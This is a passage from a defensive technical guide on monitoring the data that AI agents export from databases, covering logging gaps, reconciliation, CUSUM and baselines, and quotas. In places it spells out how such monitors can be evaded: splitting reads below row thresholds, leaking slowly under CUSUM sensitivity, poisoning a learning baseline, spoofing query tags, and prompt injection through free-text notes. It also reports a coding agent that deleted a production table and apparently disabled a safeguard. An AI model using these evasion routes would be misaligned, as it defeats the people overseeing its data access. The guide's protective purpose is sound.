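  AND q.start_time >= DATEADD(day, -1, CURRENT_TIMESTAMP());
```

The result lists each query partner_agent submitted, with its row counts, the tables it read and anything it wrote to, including the address of an outside bucket. The LEFT JOIN keeps queries that have no match in the access history. Failed queries never appear there, so an inner join would leave out an agent's refused attempts to read hr.staff.

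The access history also omits RESULT_SCAN, a function that reads the results of an earlier query. An agent could query crm.customers, then use RESULT_SCAN to write the result to another table, and the access history wouldn't connect that write to crm.customers. The query history still contains the SQL, so the retailer can search it for RESULT_SCAN. Short queries on hybrid tables, which suit fast lookups of single rows, usually appear in neither log. Snowflake reports them only in summary views, so a monitor that reads individual query records could miss thousands of small lookups.

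The data-transfer history covers only transfers to another cloud provider or region, so the partner's nightly file won't appear if the partner's bucket is in the same AWS region as the retailer's Snowflake account. When a transfer does appear, the record has no field for the user or the query. The retailer can get the file's exact size from the bucket.

Snowflake also counts the rows that a query sends to outside web services, but retries after an error can inflate that number. For a download from Snowflake's internal storage, a status of "success" means that Snowflake authorized the transfer, whether or not the file arrived.

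**BigQuery.** The jobs view is quick, but it has gaps where the retailer would most want counts. The number of bytes processed is blank for queries on tables with row-level access policies, which limit the rows each user can read, and the retailer might well put such a policy on crm.customers. When BigQuery answers a query from cached results, the view doesn't list the tables the query refers to. A script with several statements gets a summary record as well as a record for each statement, so adding them all up counts the same bytes twice.

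Google Cloud's *Introduction to audit logs in BigQuery* recommends audit logs as the primary source for security questions. They include the number of rows a query produced, which has no plain column in the jobs view, and the addresses of exported files. For exports, the retailer should use totalBytesExtracted rather than totalInputBytes, which is a billing figure unrelated to the exported file's size. The logs cut off the SQL of very long queries, so a forbidden table name near the end of one might not appear.

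**Databricks** is the only one of the three commercial platforms whose main query log has separate fields for rows read, returned and written. Its count of bytes read is less reliable, because it combines compressed data from storage with uncompressed data from a cache, and repeated reads can push it above the size of the whole table.

The log covers SQL warehouses (Databricks' machines for running SQL), serverless notebooks and jobs, and Databricks' own pipeline product. It doesn't cover notebooks on classic compute, the machines a customer sets up in its own cloud account, so an agent running there needs another source of counts. Databricks also has a table of outbound network events, but its *System tables reference* describes that table as a record of denied connections, so a transfer to an approved address leaves no entry.

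**PostgreSQL.** pgAudit records each statement and can also record which tables the statement uses. It can record row counts, though this is off by default, but not byte counts. A retailer that exports files from PostgreSQL would have to measure their size at the bucket or at a network proxy.

### Finding out which job ran a query

Suppose five of the retailer's pipelines sign in as etl_service, and the log shows that etl_service exported 41,000 rows at 2:10 a.m. Any of the five could have done it. With ordinary pipelines, an engineer could identify the right one by searching for the script that contains the same SQL. But an agent may have written that SQL for the first time that night, in which case no script contains it.

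The same problem arises when outside programs access Snowflake tables through its interface for Iceberg, an open table format. The log records the login the program used, which is typically a service account, according to Snowflake's *Horizon Iceberg REST Catalog operations in ACCESS_HISTORY*. Giving each agent a separate login is therefore worthwhile just for the log, even if all the agents need the same permissions.

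When an agent works on behalf of a person, the log needs to record more than one name. Databricks records both the user who ran a statement and the user whose privileges it used, which may differ. According to Snowflake's *Monitor query activity with Query History*, the query history screen leaves out the user for queries more than seven days old, so investigators looking further back need the year-long log behind the query above, which has a field for the user.

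Starburst sells software that runs a single query across several databases, and its agent, AIDA, turns plain-language questions into SQL. Its chief information security officer, Paras Malhotra, described AIDA's log in the Help Net Security interview *Treating AI agents like service accounts for federated query security*. For each query, Starburst records the user's prompt, the SQL AIDA generated, the user's identity, the set of data the session could use and the result of running the query. Starburst keeps this log separate from anything the model's vendor records.

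According to Malhotra, Starburst's log can show what ran, on which data and for whom, which is enough to work out who was affected by an improper query. The log may not prove whether the cause was a malicious prompt or a mistake in the model's reasoning. Malhotra also wants every agent's access token to have an expiry date and a named owner who is accountable for what the agent does.

This is a vendor's description of its own product, and nobody tested the log in the interview. Malhotra acknowledges that Starburst is still working out how to monitor programs that make their own queries, because a thousand queries a minute would be strange for a person but may be normal for an agent. AIDA stops after 25 rounds in a session, which prevents endless loops. But a single round can return a lot of data, so the retailer would also want row and byte counts in the record.

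For one night's delivery to the partner, a usable record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and owner | partner-2026-10-06, supply data manager |
| Requested by | Nightly scheduler |
| Login | partner_agent |
| Instruction | Send yesterday's orders, leaving out cancelled ones |
| Query | Full SQL and Snowflake's query number |
| Source | sales.orders, with each column used |
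| Destination | s3://partner-restock/orders/, AWS account 111122223333 |
| Volume | 41,000 rows, 4.1 MB |
| Outcome | Succeeded |

If the agent reads free text such as delivery notes, the record should also include the order numbers of the notes it read. Without them, an investigator who suspects a prompt injection would have to search every note in the table.

The scheduler that starts the job can supply the run number, the owner and the instruction, while the database supplies the query, its source and the number of rows. The scheduler can link these records by setting a query tag, a short label that Snowflake and Databricks store with each query. An agent that runs its own SQL may be able to change its tag, so a tag alone doesn't prove which job ran a query. If partner_agent runs a query with a missing or unknown tag, someone should find out why.

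### Keeping the log away from the agent

The simplest way to get a row count is to ask the agent, but its answer may be wrong when it has made a mistake or someone is misusing it, which are the cases monitoring needs to catch. An agent that meant to send 40,000 orders may report 40,000 even if it sent a different number. If it added customer records because of instructions in an injected note, the note could also include instructions to leave them out of its report. A thief using the agent's login would have an obvious reason to delete the reported count.

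The agent's own records still help explain why it did something. The documentation for ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, describes a plugin that logs users' requests, model calls and tool use to BigQuery. The database's log wouldn't contain most of this. But the plugin is part of the agent's software, so anyone who takes control of that software may be able to change or stop the logging. The retailer should treat these records as evidence of what the agent was trying to do, and take the counts from the database.

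The agent's login shouldn't be able to change or delete either kind of record. Databricks' system tables are read-only, so the agent can't edit its query history even if someone grants it access. Snowflake lets administrators decide which roles can read its usage logs, according to Snowflake's *Account Usage*, and neither of the retailer's agents needs that access. pgAudit's entries go into files on the database server, where anyone who controls the server can edit them. Sending each entry to a separate machine as soon as PostgreSQL writes it limits that risk.

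If the retailer copies its logs into an ordinary table to keep them for longer, the copies need the same protection as the originals, because an agent with write access to that table could alter its contents. The copies may also contain personal data, because an agent can write a customer's email address directly into a query. Databricks hides the SQL text from most users by default for this reason.

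### Reconciling the partner's file

Reconciliation checks that the rows read equal the rows written plus the rows deliberately dropped. One night partner_agent reads 40,600 orders and should drop 600 cancelled ones, which leaves 40,000 to send. The number of unexplained rows is:

unexplained = sent + dropped − read

When nothing is wrong, the result is 40,000 + 600 − 40,600 = 0. If 41,000 rows leave instead, it is 41,000 + 600 − 40,600 = 1,000. That file is only half a standard deviation larger than usual, so a monitor that checked only the total would probably miss it. Reconciliation finds the problem because it compares the file with that night's orders rather than with files from other nights.

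The numbers also help narrow down the cause. If the agent's only mistake had been to keep the cancelled orders, it would have sent 40,600 rows. At least 400 of the 41,000 must therefore be duplicates or come from elsewhere, such as another day's orders.

In this check, "read" means the rows the task should use as input, which may be far fewer than the rows scanned. The engine might scan a year of orders to find one day's. Since the agent shouldn't supply the figures, a separate program with its own read-only login can calculate them:

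```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS orders_read,
       COUNT_IF(status = 'cancelled') AS dropped
FROM sales.orders
  AT (TIMESTAMP => '2026-10-07 01:00:00'::TIMESTAMP_LTZ)
WHERE order_date = '2026-10-06';
```

The AT clause makes Snowflake read the table as it stood at 1 a.m. If the agent's query uses the same time, a cancellation at 1:30 a.m. can't make the two counts differ. The number of rows sent comes from rows_unloaded in the query history. If an upload fails and the agent repeats it, the log may contain two exports of 40,000 rows, so the program should reconcile each delivered file separately.

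The totals can match even if the agent swaps some rows for others. If it left out 1,000 genuine orders and added 1,000 customer records, it would still send 40,000 rows and the formula would give zero. Comparing order numbers catches this. The program lists rows in the file with an unexpected order number or none at all, then lists expected orders missing from the file. Both lists should be empty. This takes more computing than a count and requires access to the delivered file, but comparing 40,000 order numbers is a small job for a database.

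### Joins, totals and duplicates

The formula works when each input row becomes one output row or none. Many pipelines do something more complicated, including the retailer's revenue report.

**Joins can multiply rows.** If a value k appears a_k times in one table and b_k times in the other, an ordinary join on that value returns this many rows:

rows = Σ a_k × b_k

Each customer number should appear once in crm.customers, so joining 40,000 orders to their customers should return 40,000 rows. Suppose some customers have two records by mistake, and those customers placed 500 of the day's orders. The join returns each of those orders twice, which adds 500 rows and counts their revenue twice. Suppose another 500 orders came from guests with no customer record. An ordinary join drops them, so the result has 40,000 rows again, even though 500 orders are duplicated and 500 are missing.

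The program should count distinct order numbers instead of rows, which here would give 39,500. Before the join runs, it can also check that no customer number appears twice in crm.customers. If the partner wanted one row for each product in an order, the file would legitimately have more than 40,000 rows, and the expected row count would come from the table of products ordered.

Adding up totals reduces the number of rows. The revenue report might turn 40,000 orders into 12 rows, one for each region. Every order contributes to the result, so the program can't account for the difference by counting dropped rows. It can instead check amounts that should stay the same. If the orders add up to $2,400,000, the 12 regional totals should too. If the report also stores the number of orders in each region, those numbers should add up to 40,000.

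This doesn't work for averages, because the average of 12 regional averages usually isn't the average of all the orders. The report would need to store each region's total and number of orders so the program can calculate the averages.

When the agent removes duplicate orders, the number of rows it drops depends on that night's data and isn't known in advance. If duplicates are rows with the same order number, the program can count the distinct order numbers in the source, and the cleaned table should have exactly that many rows.

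Sometimes the agent has to judge whether, for example, "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at the same address are one customer, and no simple query gives the right count. The agent can put every rejected row in a separate table, with the row number of the record it kept and a short reason. The program then checks that each input row appears exactly once, either in the cleaned table or among the rejects, and a person can read a sample of the reasons.

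Reconciliation depends on knowing what the output should look like. When an agent answers analysts' unpredictable questions, there is no expected file to compare its output with, so the retailer would have to judge its transfers by their volume and source tables.

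## How does a monitor tell an unexpected transfer from a normal one?

A monitor compares each new count with a baseline, which is the volume a pipeline normally moves and how much that volume usually varies. For partner_agent, the baseline is 40,000 rows a night with a standard deviation of 2,000. The retailer has to choose how far from the baseline a count must be to raise an alarm. With a lower threshold, the monitor detects smaller leaks but raises more false alarms for people to investigate.

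### Ceilings and standard scores

The simplest monitor has a fixed ceiling, L, and raises an alarm when the night's count, x, is higher:

x > L

A ceiling of 50,000 rows would catch an export of all 2,000,000 customers. The retailer can use it from the first night, because setting it only requires knowing roughly how many orders come in each day. But on an average night partner_agent could add almost 10,000 customer records to the file without reaching the ceiling, and a sale day with 55,000 orders would cause a false alarm. A ceiling suits revenue_agent better, because the retailer can set it just above the size of the short confirmation that agent usually sends.

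A standard score measures how far a count is from the average, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Exporting the whole customer table scores (2,000,000 − 40,000) / 2,000 = 980. A common threshold is 3, which for this file means 46,000 rows. If the counts follow a bell curve, normal transfers exceed that threshold about once in 741 nights, or roughly every two years.

A leak of 1,000 rows a night adds only 0.5 to the score, so the score reaches the threshold of 3 only on a night that is already busy. During the leak, the score passes the threshold about once every 161 nights. By then about 161,000 rows would have leaked, and the alarm would look like the result of strong sales.

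The same formula works for the average number of bytes per row. If that average is usually 100 bytes, with a standard deviation of 2 bytes from night to night, and added names and email addresses raise it to 145, the score is 22.5.

### Old accidents and skewed counts

One extreme night can spoil a baseline. Suppose the monitor learns from these seven nights, the last of which included an accidental export of the customer table that nobody removed from the history:

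37,000; 38,500; 39,500; 40,000; 41,000; 42,500; 2,000,000

The mean is now about 320,000 rows and the standard deviation about 741,000. A second export of the whole customer table would score only 2.3, so a threshold of 3 would miss it.

A score based on the median avoids this problem:

score = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the counts from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the counts follow a bell curve. For the seven nights, the median is 40,000 and the MAD is 1,500, so a second export scores 881.

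The median is also a better guide to a typical day when the counts are skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. But the score can be too sensitive for such counts. Suppose an agent that answers analysts' questions reads 200 rows on a typical day, with a MAD of 100, and sometimes reads 5,000 rows for a good reason. Each 5,000-row day would score 32. The retailer could instead score the logarithm of the count, which shrinks the gap between large and small values, or compare each count with the largest values that normally occur.

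### Microsoft Sentinel's query for Azure SQL

Microsoft Sentinel, a service that collects a company's logs and searches them for threats, uses the second approach. *Azure Sentinel SQL Solution Query Deep-Dive* (McElroy and Karpovsky, 2021) explains one of its queries, which looks for unusually large results from Azure SQL, Microsoft's cloud database.

By default, the query examines the statements that ran in the last hour and compares the number of rows each one returned with the previous 14 days in the same database. It calculates two scores:

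Z = (x − mean) / (standard deviation + 1)

Q = (x − P99) / (P99 − P50 + 1)

P50 is the median, and P99 is the value that 99% of past counts don't exceed. Adding 1 prevents division by zero when every past count was the same. The query raises an alarm only if Z and Q are both above 3 and the statement returned more than 500 rows. Administrators can change all three limits.

If the retailer applied these formulas to the partner's nightly file, P99 would be about 44,650 rows, and Q would pass 3 only above about 58,600 rows. A standard score alone passes 3 at 46,000 rows, so the query would be less sensitive, but it would cause fewer false alarms on counts that are naturally skewed.

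The published code groups statements by database, not by account. Suppose that over two weeks a database handles 100,000 one-row lookups from a website and a nightly query that returns 40,000 rows. P99 is then 1 and the mean is about 7, so the next ordinary nightly result has a Z of 84 and a Q of 39,999, and there would be an alarm every night. Also grouping by account and application would fix this, as McElroy and Karpovsky's queries for manual investigations already do.

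Regrouping can also leave a job with too little training data. The query is meant to give a score of zero until it has at least 20 past statements, and a job with one statement a night supplies only 14 in two weeks. The retailer would need a training period closer to 30 days, the longest that McElroy and Karpovsky recommend. It should also rewrite the check for the 20-statement minimum, because the published code uses the highest row number in the training data. Rows are numbered across the whole log, so a database with three past statements could still pass.

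The query also scores each statement separately, so an agent could read all 2,000,000 customers in 5,000 statements of 400 rows each without any statement exceeding the 500-row minimum. Adding up each account's rows by hour or night before scoring would expose this.

The installed copy of the query is worth checking before use. Sentinel has a related rule for rows that a statement changes or deletes, and a forum user, lfg524 (2025), reported in *Affected rows stateful anomaly on database* that the two rules contained identical code. Another user replied that this might be a mistake. It's unclear from the thread whether all customers had the same copy, but a rule that counts changed rows would miss a large read.

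### Weekdays and seasons

Suppose the retailer's weekend trade grows until the file averages 38,000 rows on weekdays and 52,000 on Saturdays and Sundays, with a standard deviation of 2,000 within each group. A monitor that pools all seven days calculates a mean of 42,000 and a standard deviation of about 6,600. If partner_agent sends 58,000 rows on a Tuesday, the transfer's score is only 2.4 when compared with all seven days, but 10 when compared with other weekdays.

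A baseline can allow for both weekday and season:

expected = weekday average × season factor

z = (x − expected) / standard deviation of past errors

If December is normally 1.5 times as busy as an average month, the expected count for a December weekday is 57,000 rows. The standard deviation should be calculated from the differences between past counts and their own expected values.

Some existing tools make similar adjustments. Watcher, a program that monitors data pipelines, compares similar periods with each other, according to Watcher's *Anomaly Detection*. Microsoft Sentinel has a built-in function, series_decompose_anomalies, that separates regular patterns in a series from the rest of the data. *Demystifying Anomaly Detection in Microsoft Sentinel using KQL* (Kausd, 2025) explains the function's mathematics with examples such as login attempts and firewall logs.

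Getting enough history is difficult. Two weeks of data include only two Saturdays, too few for a useful standard deviation, and a year includes only one December. The retailer can group similar days, as the example does with weekdays and weekends, or compare the file's size with the number of orders in sales.orders, which also rises and falls with the season.

### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum, usually called a CUSUM, can find a leak that is too small to notice on any one night. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. The monitor calculates each night's standard score, subtracts a small allowance, k, and adds the result to a running total, S:

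Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

The total starts at zero and can't fall below it. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, h. On normal nights the allowance pulls the total back toward zero, but if the volume has risen by more than the allowance, the total tends to climb.

The best allowance is half the increase the monitor is meant to find, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides. With independent, bell-shaped counts, that choice finds the increase sooner on average than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms. A leak of 1,000 rows is 0.5 standard deviations, so the retailer sets k to 0.25. Here are five nights from such a monitor:

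| Night | Rows | Score | Score minus 0.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,500 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 39,000 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 43,000 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 42,000 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 40,500 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.00 |

If the total later passes the threshold without returning to zero, the best estimate is that the leak began on night 3, the first night after the last zero. The retailer then knows which files to check first.

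The average wait for an alarm comes from a formula that the statistician David Siegmund published in 1985. If the true increase is d standard deviations, the average number of nights is approximately:

N = [e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²), where Δ = d − k and b = h + 1.166

With a threshold of 5, b is 6.166. For the leak of 1,000 rows a night, Δ is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so 2Δb is 3.083 and N is (0.046 + 3.083 − 1) / 0.125, or about 17 nights. By then the partner would have received about 17,000 rows that it shouldn't have. With no leak, Δ is −0.25 and the same formula gives about 142 nights between false alarms.

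A false alarm every five months may be acceptable for one pipeline. A higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer without delaying detection by as much. The thresholds in the last three rows of this table come from a list in Bourazas, and Siegmund's formula gives the detection times:

| Threshold | Nights between false alarms | Nights to find the leak | Rows lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 142 | 17 | 17,000 |
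| 5.597 | 200 | 19 | 19,000 |
| 7.267 | 500 | 26 | 26,000 |
| 8.585 | 1,000 | 31 | 31,000 |

These are averages, and a particular leak may run for much longer. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, simulated a chart that combines several measurements into one sum. For an increase of 0.5 standard deviations, the average wait was 21.67 observations, very close to the 21.72 given by Siegmund's formula. But individual waits had a spread of 17.65, nearly as large as the average.

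A thief who knows the settings can also send less each night. If the leak is 500 rows a night, the increase equals the allowance, so Δ is zero and the formula above doesn't work. Chen and colleagues give N = b² for this case, which comes to an average wait of 38 nights and a loss of 19,000 rows. At 200 rows a night, the average wait is 78 nights, more than half the normal interval between false alarms, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a leak.

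The false-alarm figures also assume that one night's count doesn't depend on the last, but busy nights often follow busy nights. In an example from Bourazas, half of each night's deviation carries over to the next, and this cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 nights to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each count from the previous ones and add up the prediction errors instead.

A CUSUM with a small allowance takes two or more nights to flag some sudden jumps that a standard score would flag immediately. Both methods take little compute, so a monitor can run them together.

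### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if bad transfers are rare. Suppose a large company has 10,000 pipeline runs a day and one run in 100,000 moves data it shouldn't. The monitor detects 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of good ones. Over 100 days, the company can expect these results:

| Runs | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9 |
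| Good | 999,990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms are real, which is 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of runs that are bad, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

Even if the monitor caught every bad run, the share would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 8%.

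CUSUMs have the same problem. If each of 10,000 nightly pipelines had a CUSUM with a threshold of 5, the company would get about 70 false alarms a day. With the threshold of 8.585, it would still get 10 a day.

Narrow permissions help because a pipeline that can't reach both sensitive data and an outside endpoint needs less monitoring. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 daily runs can reach both, and all the bad runs are among them. Monitoring only those 200 would produce one false alarm every five days, and about 31% of alarms would be real. The company would still find the same nine bad runs in 100 days.

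### Monitors that learn more than volume

Researchers have also tried to reduce errors by giving monitors more information about each query. *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems* (Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that built profiles from the data users received. For each numeric column in a result, the system recorded the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. For each text column, it recorded the number of values and how many were different.

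They tested this on a university's graduate admissions database, using real queries from staff, faculty and the department chair. In one test, the system had to tell which of two roles a query came from, as it would need to if someone were using another person's login. The best method for these profiles identified the correct role in 91.5% to 100% of cases.

Finding data harvesting was harder. Mathew and colleagues made small changes to ordinary queries, such as replacing AND with OR, which can return far more data even though the query looks much the same. A method that checked each statistic separately, with a threshold of three standard deviations, caught 87% of these queries. It also raised false alarms on 15% to 26% of normal queries, depending on whether it used the whole result or a sample of 10 or 20 rows, and Mathew and colleagues called these rates too high. At 10,000 runs a day,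 a 15% rate would mean 1,500 false alarms.

*Hunting the Unknown* (Costante, den Hartog and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that produced far fewer false alarms and is also easier to understand. It keeps histograms of how often each user's queries involve particular tables, columns, hours and network addresses. The histograms can also cover the number of rows and bytes in the result, and the values it contains. A query raises an alarm if any of these features falls in a range that is rare or new for that user, and the alarm names the unusual feature. If partner_agent selected email addresses for the first time, the alarm would name that column.

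The researchers used 2,349,198 real transactions from a large IT company with about 100 users. They trained the system on 70% of the transactions and tested it on the rest. The database's security administrator wrote 107 malicious queries, such as attempts to read other employees' passwords. The system caught all of them and raised false alarms on 1.65% of normal transactions. Earlier systems had false-alarm rates of 12% to 15% on the same data.

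A security officer can mark an unusual feature as harmless, which removes every alarm caused by that feature alone. Seven such corrections reduced the number of false alarms from 11,596 to 318, or 0.05% of transactions. This reduction was measured on the same test data that produced the alarms, so the rate on new queries could be higher. Costante and colleagues cite about 0.01% as the false alarm rate at which network traffic monitors become usable.

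This result is little evidence for or against counting rows, because the company's log had no information about query results. The 107 attacks differed from normal queries in their text and context. In a smaller test on a simulated hospital system, a general practitioner used normal-looking queries to read the records of patients with HIV. The detection system caught none of the 26 queries when it had no information about their results and 21 when it did, while false alarms rose from 1.09% to 1.41%.

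Neither study tested an AI agent. A monitor that learns which columns and tables a user normally queries would probably raise more false alarms on an agent that writes new SQL every night. If the agent has a fixed job, such as producing the partner's file, the contents and size of its results may vary less than its queries.

Costante and colleagues also scored each query on its own and acknowledged that their system could miss an attack split across several queries or sessions. In *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, Sallam argues for tracking users' actions over time for this reason. A CUSUM tracks volume over time, but it can't show whether separate queries had a common purpose.

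A monitor can also look for unusual connections. Shpak (2025), a developer at IBM, describes a method that identifies them in real time and can control access before the connection opens. The method might catch a thief using partner_agent's credential from a new network address, but a misled agent would connect as usual.

### Backfills, new pipelines and irregular work

A backfill is a run that loads or sends old data again, perhaps because an earlier run failed. Suppose the partner loses a month of files and asks for them again. The agent has to send 30 × 40,000 = 1,200,000 rows, which scores 580.

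The retailer should declare the backfill in advance, giving the source, destination, dates, expected number of rows and an expiry time. The monitor can then compare the transfer with the declared number. Switching off the alarm for the night would be risky because a copy of the customer table would also go unnoticed. Even a 1% tolerance on this backfill would allow 12,000 customer records to be copied unnoticed, so the expected number should come from an exact count of the old orders. Someone other than the agent should approve the declaration, and the monitor should leave the backfill out of its baseline.

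A new pipeline has no baseline, and two weeks of history isn't always enough to establish one. If the true standard deviation is 2,000, an estimate from 14 nights will usually fall between 1,240 and 2,760. At the low end, a threshold of 3 estimated standard deviations would produce a false alarm about once a month.

Commercial monitors have waiting periods for similar reasons. Palo Alto Networks' *An Azure SQL database was exported from a production subscription* lists an activation period of 14 days and a training period of 30 days for that alert. An agent could do a lot of damage in its first two weeks, when it may also be most likely to make mistakes. The retailer can set a fixed ceiling during this time and have someone check each file.

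A monitor can also use similar pipelines as a baseline. Microsoft says that Sentinel's behavior analytics compare each user or device with its own history, its peers and the whole organization. For partner_agent, the peers might be other agents that send files to suppliers. This works only if the agents do similar jobs, because a peer that sends 5,000,000 rows a night would make a copy of the customer table look small.

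An agent whose work varies every day may never have a useful baseline for total volume. Suppose the agent that answers analysts' questions reads about 3,200 rows on a typical day, and the base-10 logarithm of its daily total has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would go off at about 794,000 rows, so the agent could read 500,000 customer records in a day without triggering it.

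It's better to give each type of work its own baseline. A request for a sales total should return a few rows, while a request for a mailing list may legitimately return thousands. The scheduler or the analyst should choose the type, because an agent could label a large export as a mailing list. For work that fits no type, a low limit on rows from crm.customers is more useful than a statistical score, even if analysts sometimes have to ask for an exception.

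### A baseline that learns the leak

Many monitors recalculate the baseline from recent nights, which lets them adapt as the business grows, but a continuing leak also raises the baseline. If partner_agent starts sending an extra 1,000 rows every night, a 14-night average will reach 41,000 after two weeks, and the leak will then look normal.

This can defeat a CUSUM as well. The leak adds 0.5 to the score on the first night, but the addition shrinks as the average catches up, and after about a week it's smaller than the allowance of 0.25. By then the leak has added, on average, only about 1 to the running total, and the threshold is 5.

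A leak can also grow gradually. If the file grew by 1% a night, it would double in 70 nights, but its standard score against the previous 14 nights would typically stay below 2.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the baseline. The retailer picks a period that someone has checked, such as a month in which every file reconciled with its orders, and the monitor uses it until a person approves a new one. Before approving it, that person should check that sales.orders has grown as much as the file. A frozen baseline will cause more false alarms when trade grows, but those alarms prompt someone to compare the file with sales.orders, which would expose a leak.

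Freezing doesn't help if the leak began before the training period. Costante and colleagues addressed this by letting an expert inspect the learned profiles and mark rare behavior as suspicious, even if it appeared in the training data. But a leak that happened every night wouldn't be rare, so the retailer still needs to check the contents of the files it trains on.

### Alarms about data quality

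Many companies already count rows to find broken pipelines. Elementary, a data-testing tool, has a test that counts a table's rows by day. By default, it trains on 14 days of counts and tests the last two days, according to Elementary's *volume_anomalies*. Another tool, Watcher, can monitor how long a pipeline takes and how many rows it inserts, updates or marks as deleted.

These tools use much the same statistics as a security monitor, but engineers set them up for different reasons:

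| | Data-quality monitor | Security monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Missing, late or duplicate rows | Rows sent to the wrong place |
| Usual count | Rows in the finished table | Rows and bytes that leave |
| Unusual direction | Low or high | Mostly high |
| First response | Repair the data and run the job again | Keep the evidence and check the destination |

A data-quality test on analytics.revenue wouldn't detect customer records in the partner's bucket, because the revenue table would be normal. McElroy and Karpovsky note that unusually few affected rows can also matter for security, because they may be a sign of someone exploring a database by hand before an attack.

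The two teams can share the counts and baselines, but they should agree on who handles an alarm. If the partner's file is twice its normal size, an engineer may assume the agent duplicated the orders, then replace the file and close the alert. If the extra rows turn out to be customer records, the retailer will have lost the best evidence of what it sent. The engineer should keep a copy of the file and its log entries before running the job again, and call the security team if any row doesn't match an order.

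## How early can volume monitoring stop a transfer?

A monitor that reads logs can't react until the database has written them, and the transfer continues in the meantime. The loss depends on how fast the data moves and on three delays:

rows lost = rate × (logging delay + detection delay + response delay)

Suppose someone mistakenly lets partner_agent read crm.customers, and the agent exports the table to the partner's bucket at 5,000 rows a second. All 2,000,000 rows are gone in 400 seconds, but Snowflake's query history can take 45 minutes to show the query. If the monitor then needs 10 minutes to notice the count and a person needs 25 minutes to stop the agent, the total delay is 80 minutes. The retailer would lose the whole table unless the agent copied it slowly:

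| Rate | Time to copy the table | Rows lost in 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rows a second | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 2,000,000 |
| 500 rows a second | 67 minutes | 2,000,000 |
| 100 rows a second | 5.6 hours | 480,000 |
| 10 rows a second | 2.3 days | 48,000 |

Even the slower rates are based on an agent that uses many small queries. Logs often give a query's final row count only after the query ends, so if the agent copied the table in one long query, the monitor might have no count to check until the copy was complete.

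A late alarm is still useful if the error would happen again the next night. But to protect most of the table on the first night, the retailer needs a control that acts before or during the transfer.

### A cap during the transfer

The retailer could send the partner's file through a small program that counts rows as they pass and closes the connection at 60,000. At 5,000 rows a second, the program would stop the copy after 12 seconds, with 3% of the customer table in the bucket.

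A lower cap wouldn't help much. The genuine file has about 40,000 rows, so the cap has to allow at least that many, and the agent could send 40,000 customer records in 8 seconds. But a lower cap would limit how many extra rows the agent can add to a genuine file. A separate program could count the night's orders first and set the cap to that number.

The cap should apply to the whole night rather than to each export. Otherwise, the agent could send the customer table in 34 files of fewer than 60,000 rows each. But a nightly cap can also block a legitimate export if the agent has to repeat an upload. If the first attempt fails after 39,000 rows and the second needs to send 40,000, the total would be 79,000, which exceeds the cap. Someone then has to check the partial file and approve another attempt.

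A fixed cap can also cut off a legitimate file on a busy day. If the retailer has 62,000 orders during a sale, a cap of 60,000 rows leaves out 2,000 of them. The partner might restock from the incomplete file without realizing that orders are missing. The program should delete the partial file, or upload under a temporary name that the partner's system ignores and rename the file once it is complete.

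### Quotas in the database engine

Some databases can enforce limits themselves. Altinity's *Is It Safe?*, a blog post from a company that sells services for the ClickHouse database, shows how to set up a restricted role for an AI agent. The role can only read data, can't run any operation for more than 60 seconds, and can't run more than 100 queries in any 60 seconds.

These limits would slow a copy of the customer table but not prevent it. At 5,000 rows a second, one query could return 300,000 rows before the time limit ended it, so seven queries could copy the whole table. The limit of 100 queries a minute wouldn't affect that copy, but it would slow an agent that looks up customers one at a time, which would need at least 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks, to read them all.

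ClickHouse quotas can also limit the rows and bytes a user reads or receives in a set period, which would suit the retailer better. An honest agent that exceeds a quota gets an error and has to wait for the next period. With a daily quota, the partner's file could be a day late unless an administrator raises it.

The agent must not be able to change its own limits. Altinity describes an AI coding agent that deleted a production table on June 3 while doing an unrelated task. ClickHouse can block deletion of tables above a size limit, but the agent appears to have set that limit to zero, which turns the protection off. An agent could also remove a row quota if its login had permission to change it.

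BigQuery's limit on bytes billed acts before a query starts. Whoever submits the query can set a maximum, and BigQuery does not run the query if the estimated bytes billed exceed it. The limit exists to control costs, so it measures how much data the query scans rather than how much it returns.

This can make the limit almost useless against a leak. Suppose sales.orders holds three years of orders, or about 44 million rows of 100 bytes each, and isn't divided by date. Finding one day's orders then means scanning the whole table, about 4.4 GB, so the retailer sets the limit at 5 GB. The names and email addresses in crm.customers take up only 90 MB, so an agent could read all of them in one query and use less than 2% of the limit.

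BigQuery can also export a table to a bucket through an extract job, which isn't subject to the limit because it doesn't run a query. The limit is set on each query, so an agent that submits its own queries could leave it out. To prevent that, the retailer would have to add the limit in software that the agent can't change, or use BigQuery's daily per-user quotas, which also measure the data that queries process.

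A legitimate query that exceeds the limit fails before it moves any data, so nobody has to clean up a partial file. BigQuery sometimes rejects queries that would have stayed within the limit, because its advance estimate for some tables is an upper bound. The agent can try again with fewer columns or a shorter date range.

### Holding the file until someone has counted it

The retailer can avoid having to stop a transfer in progress by making the agent write to a holding area, such as the partner.outbox table. A separate program then checks the rows against the night's orders, checks the columns, and uploads the file only if everything matches.
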